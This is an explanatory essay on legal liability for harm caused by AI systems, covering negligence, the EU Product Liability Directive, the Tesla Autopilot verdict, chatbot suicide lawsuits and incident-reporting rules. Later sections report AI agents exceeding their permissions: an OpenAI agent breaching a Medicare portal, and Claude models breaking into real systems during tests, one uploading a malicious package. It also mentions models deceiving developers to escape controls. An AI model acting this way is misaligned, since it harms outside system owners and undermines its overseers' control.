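Contracts can shift responsibility further than any of these principles would support. The model maker might forbid medical use or cap its liability in its terms. The triage firm might state in its own terms that clinicians are responsible for all decisions, and the hospital might then adopt a policy requiring nurses to verify every recommendation. Each document looks reasonable by itself, but together they leave the most responsibility with the nurses, who have the least information and money.

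Suppliers have a serious argument for such terms. A model maker that charges a cent per request can't price in the risk of a death in a hospital it has never heard of, but a company that sells triage tools can estimate that risk, insure against it and charge hospitals accordingly. If suppliers couldn't limit their liability, they might raise prices for everyone or stop serving medical customers.

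This works only if the customer can assess the risk it accepts and can refuse a bad deal. A small medical firm may have only three or four suitable models to choose from, all with similar terms, and no means of testing them as thoroughly as their makers do. The opt-out in Article 25 adds to the imbalance, because a single sentence excluding high-risk use can relieve the original provider of the duty to disclose known faults. Schnurr asks whether a provider should also need technical safeguards to back up such a sentence. A sensible minimum would be to deny the opt-out to a provider that knows about the high-risk use and keeps charging for it. For example, a model maker that helps a triage firm set up its account shouldn't be able to rely on terms that forbid triage.

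## What happens when an AI system causes harm?

When an AI system injures someone, the victim can sue for compensation, and the developer may have to report the incident, repair the system or withdraw it. Compensation and these duties are independent, so a company may pay damages for a system that stays on sale, or recall one that has not injured anyone.

### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence claim against a developer or deployer, a victim has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A patient whom a triage tool wrongly sent home could sue the firm that built the tool for poor testing, and the hospital for giving its nurses too little time. Under strict product liability, the victim has to show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. These claims are mostly against manufacturers and sellers, so the hospital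 wouldn't normally face one.

Reasonable care can require more than an industry usually does. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, recall an American case from 1932 about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court held that the owner should have fitted it, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. The judge, Learned Hand, turned this comparison into a formula in 1947. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

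$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how much it would lower the probability of harm, and *L* is the size of the loss. If a €50 sensor would cut a delivery robot's lifetime chance of causing a €1 million injury by 1 in 10,000, it prevents €100 of expected harm, so the developer should fit it. This is less demanding than the British ALARP test, under which a company may have to spend several times the benefit.

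Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary guidance such as the NIST framework may already carry legal weight in the US, because a claimant can use it to show what a careful developer does.

### Can a known error rate be a defect?

Under American law, a product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, an unreasonably dangerous design, or inadequate warnings. Manufacturing faults rarely matter for a trained model, since every copy is the same, so disputes are usually about design or warnings.

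Suppose a skin-cancer app misses 4 melanomas in every 100, while doctors working without it miss 8. A patient whose melanoma the app missed sues the developer. A single error shouldn't be enough to prove the app defective, because every medical model makes errors. But a court also shouldn't rule out a defect just because the app beats the average doctor, since that would let the developer leave in a fault that would cost almost nothing to fix.

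Many American courts ask instead whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The developer could have lowered the app's alarm threshold so that it missed only 2 melanomas in 100. A jury might well decide that the developer should have done this if it meant 10 unnecessary biopsies for each extra melanoma found, but probably not if it meant 1,000. Good average accuracy wouldn't protect the developer if the app missed far more melanomas on dark skin, because a patient with dark skin could argue that better training images would have avoided the error.

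The patient must also show that the other design would have caught this particular melanoma. This is easier to prove for an AI system than for a doctor, because an expert can run both designs on the stored photograph, but nobody can repeat a doctor's examination under the same conditions. The comparison is possible only if somebody has kept the photograph and the version of the model used that day.

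### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive lists software as a product, which had been in doubt. Its recitals, which explain its purpose and appear in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers, even if customers use the software only through the cloud.

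The recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health advice told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot developer might argue that its product's advice is information too. The better view is probably that the advice is something the software does, since the recitals accept that software can cause damage "through its execution". No court has yet decided this under the new directive.

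Under the directive, a victim can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of private data. Discrimination and purely financial loss don't trigger liability by themselves, so a rejected job applicant can't use the directive against the maker of a biased CV filter. Companies can't claim for their own losses either.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". The recitals explain that "a person" means the public at large, and that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The developer of the skin-cancer app therefore can't avoid liability just by printing the app's error rate in the instructions. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm has failed to do so. This makes a forklift's emergency brake easier to challenge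 than a visitor counter that uses the same model. But the failure is only one circumstance a court considers, and the public can hardly expect a brake to detect every person. A product also isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

#### Updates and learning

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The European Union has removed this defence for software defects, including those caused by updates or missing safety updates, as long as the product is within the manufacturer's control. That control continues while the manufacturer can supply updates.

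If a delivery robot is safe when it goes on sale but later retraining makes it worse at detecting children, the developer is liable for the resulting injuries. The developer is also liable if the robot learns unsafe behaviour by itself on the pavement. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, but a developer that fails to issue a necessary one may have to pay for the resulting harm.

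Anyone who substantially modifies another manufacturer's product and then supplies it or puts it into service becomes liable as a manufacturer. So does an organisation that builds a product for its own use. A hospital that develops its own triage tool could therefore face a product liability claim, whereas one that buys a tool and follows the instructions could not.

A developer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the developer controlled the product. This defence is hard to apply to AI because a developer always knows that its model will make some mistakes, but may have no way to find out which. If the robot fails to detect a crouching child, the developer might say that no known test covers every posture. The child's lawyers can answer that anyone could have tested that posture. The standard is the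 most advanced knowledge available, not what the developer itself knew, so the developer gains nothing by skipping tests. Member states may abolish the defence.

#### Evidence and presumptions

A pedestrian knocked over by a robot has no access to its logs. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the robot obviously malfunctioned, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.

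A further presumption applies in complex cases. If the pedestrian would still find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to her injury, she only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The European Union gives machine learning as an example, and says that claimants shouldn't have to explain an AI system's particular characteristics to show why proof is difficult. If the developer's records show five similar collisions at dusk, she may be able to win without knowing what the network failed to recognise. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the robot had already stopped when she tripped over it.

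Under the recitals, leaving out legally required logging also counts as a breach, so the product is presumed defective. For now this helps little with AI, because the AI Act's logging rules don't apply yet. Until they do, a developer whose robot keeps no records could be in a better position than one whose records point to a fault.

No contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the directive, though a model maker's terms may determine which company ultimately bears the cost.

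#### The directive that the EU abandoned

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier, including some against deployers. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025. Someone harmed by a biased CV filter, or by a hospital that ignored the instructions for its AI tool, therefore has to rely on national law, which varies between countries.

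### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on driving automation came from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

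Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to make sure they paid attention. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation is Tesla's 33% share of a total of about $129 million.

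Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarises a brief in which business groups object that the verdict would force carmakers to add features that aren't standard in the industry. The 1932 tugboat case is a good answer to that objection. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million.

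If the verdict stands, a developer can't escape liability by pointing to the user's carelessness when its design made that carelessness more likely or more dangerous. But the driver still received two-thirds of the blame, so anyone who uses such a system, including a company with a fleet, should expect to be held liable for inattention.

Under the EU's new directive, a driver's fault doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes a bystander. If the same crash happened there, Tesla would owe the whole $129 million, on the jury's figures, and could then try to recover McGee's share from him. Tesla would still owe less in total than in Florida, because the directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages.

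### Chatbots and the deaths of users

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life. He had been using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas in the conversations, a narrower ruling than the title of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) suggests. She also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

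The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the judge let a claim proceed that Google was liable as the maker of a component. A company that provides the model behind somebody else's app could face a similar claim.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death (Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025)). They are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports an allegation that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about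 self-harm. This allegation fits the alternative-design test well. OpenAI denies responsibility. It has said that ChatGPT told Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

No court has ruled on the Raines' claims. In February 2026 a judge combined their case with eleven others, against their wishes, and paused all twelve until a new judge took over. The order is in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There were 33 cases by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

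OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which strict product liability wouldn't apply. American courts have disagreed about whether software platforms are products (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). If OpenAI wins this point, the families will have to prove negligence, which depends much more on what the company knew and could have foreseen.

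Foreseeability is already in dispute in a woman's lawsuit against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence becomes weaker once somebody has told the company about a particular user. The company can then suspend that user's account, whereas a carmaker in the 1980s had no comparable way to stop one dangerous driver. In April 2026 a woman said that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her, and a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended for several weeks (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

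### Monitoring, reporting and recall

Lawsuits usually start after somebody has noticed the harm, so Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how their systems perform in use. Individual deployers often have too little data to detect a problem. Suppose an update doubles a triage tool's dangerous errors from 10 to 20 in every 100,000 patients. A hospital with 100,000 patients a year would expect 0.8 errors a month before the update and 1.7 afterwards, and couldn't distinguish the increase from chance. If 100 such hospitals sent their figures to the provider, the monthly total would rise from about 83 to 167, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance.

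Several rules set deadlines for telling the authorities.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents with models that pose systemic risk | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
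| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| US vehicle safety law | Safety defects in vehicles | 5 working days after the manufacturer determines that there is a defect |

Article 73 will have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply. The deadlines for reporting incidents generally run from when the company learns of the incident or of its own part in it, so a company that monitors badly can report late without breaking the rule. Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, and to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. This could delay an urgent repair, though a provider can largely avoid the problem by saving a copy of the faulty version first.

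A software recall is often a remote update, which can reach a whole fleet overnight. A developer that runs its model in the cloud can withdraw it just as quickly. A developer can do neither with a model whose weights are public.

### Three tests from 2026

#### Waymo on the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

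Waymo could see the problem in its cars' records, and the police saw it on the road. The company has to report safety defects to the federal vehicle regulator. Both Waymo and the state stopped the cars. Liability would have achieved nothing at this point, because nobody had suffered harm to sue over. California could act because it requires permits, and it could ban only freeway driving while the cars kept working on city streets, where their safety record is good.

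#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The reporting duties fit this incident badly. Australia's data breach law puts the main duty on whoever holds the data, but here that organisation didn't know about the breach. SB 53 mostly defines critical safety incidents by death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Any report under SB 53 would have gone to California's emergency services office, not to the Australian government.

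OpenAI was best placed to stop the agent, and the portal's operator could have closed the gap if it had known about it. A better rule would require a developer that discovers its agent has entered a system without permission to tell the system's owner within a few days. The owner needs that information to check what the agent copied, even if the damage looks small to the developer.

#### Break-ins during tests

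Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

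Anthropic had the records of the tests and could have prevented the break-ins most easily, by checking the network connection before each test. The outsiders might have seen only an unexplained intrusion. Negligence is therefore a natural claim for the victims. The new EU directive would help them little, because it doesn't compensate companies for damage to their business systems. The models' belief that they were in a simulation might help explain their behaviour, but it is no defence for the company that set up the test.

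Clear reporting duties are hard to find. Under SB 53's definition, most break-ins that injure nobody would not have to be reported, and the EU AI Act may not cover tests before release. State consumer law might fill part of the gap. When eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

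### Can liability replace prior approval?

Supporters of liability point out that a court can examine how a product hurt people, whereas a regulator has to predict how it might. The jury in the Tesla case could consider the intersection, the phone and the warnings together. Liability also gives a company a reason to keep improving a product after it has passed every required test, and it doesn't delay a useful system over dangers that never materialise.

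In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argues that liability works well when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, but badly when a company couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. AI companies usually do know more, so the case for liability depends largely on whether they could pay and whether they would be likely to face a lawsuit.

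#### Harm larger than the company

Suppose a developer has assets of $1 billion and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year but the developer's expected loss by only $500,000, so a developer that responded only to liability wouldn't buy it.

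Kierans and colleagues compare this problem with nuclear power. Since 1957 the US has capped the industry's liability for a nuclear accident at roughly the amount it can insure. Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but the damage may exceed it. They suggest a similar bargain for AI, in which developers would get limited liability in return for certified safety practices. Certification would then have to provide much of the incentive for safety that liability was supposed to provide. The EU's product liability directive forbids such caps, but a bankrupt company still can't pay. In such cases, the directive lets member states compensate victims through special schemes, preferably without public money.

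Compulsory insurance is a partial remedy. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will want evidence of safety and can charge careless developers more. This works well for forklifts because they have accident records. But an insurer knows no more than anyone else about the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and its assets are limited too.

#### Harm that nobody sues over

If a chatbot's bad tax advice costs 10 million people $5 each, the total loss is $50 million, but no individual has a reason to hire a lawyer. Class actions and public authorities can handle some of these cases. Bernard and Hendrix report that eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and that the states' examples of harm range from encouraging suicide to giving poor tax advice. A state can combine such harms in one case without showing that every user lost enough to justify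 a lawsuit.

Other harm is impossible to trace to a developer. A criminal who uses a chatbot to plan an attack won't keep the conversation as evidence, and if the model's weights are public, the developer may have no record of it either. If only one victim in four could identify the responsible developer, ordinary damages would cover a quarter of the harm, and the developer would have too little reason to prevent it.

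Courts could correct this by making the developer pay four times the harm in each successful case. A punitive award of three times the compensation, on top of the compensation itself, would reach that total. This is the limit that the three attorneys general want in the Tesla appeal. However, American courts award punitive damages for especially bad conduct, not to make up for missing claims. The correction also fails if no victim can trace the harm to its source.

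#### Time

The Key Largo crash happened in April 2019, the jury reached its verdict more than six years later, and the appeal is still pending. A frontier developer may release a dozen models in that time. Early settlements avoid the delay, but they leave other companies without a court decision to learn from. Even if the developer has already replaced the model, a lawsuit can still compensate the victims and change how the company designs the next one, but it can't stop harm that is under way.

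#### Using both

Liability could deal with much of the harm caused by a delivery robot or a forklift, because the injuries are visible, investigators can usually identify the machine, and an insurer can cover the losses. The argument for a check before release is much stronger for a model that could help to cause a catastrophe, because the developer could never pay for the damage. A check before release is also needed where one undetected fault could injure thousands of people before the first case reached court.

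Safety approval doesn't have to protect a manufacturer from liability. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that followed every safety rule can still be liable, unless following the rules is what made the product defective. In the United States, approval sometimes does block lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of the riskiest medical devices blocks most state-law claims that their design was unsafe. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) let such claims proceed against devices cleared through the lighter 510(k) route, which most AI devices have used, so a patient harmed by one of these can still ask a jury to decide whether its design was safe enough. If Congress created a federal approval for frontier models, it would have to decide whether approval should also protect developers from lawsuits. That protection would be hard to justify while the tests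 can miss so much.
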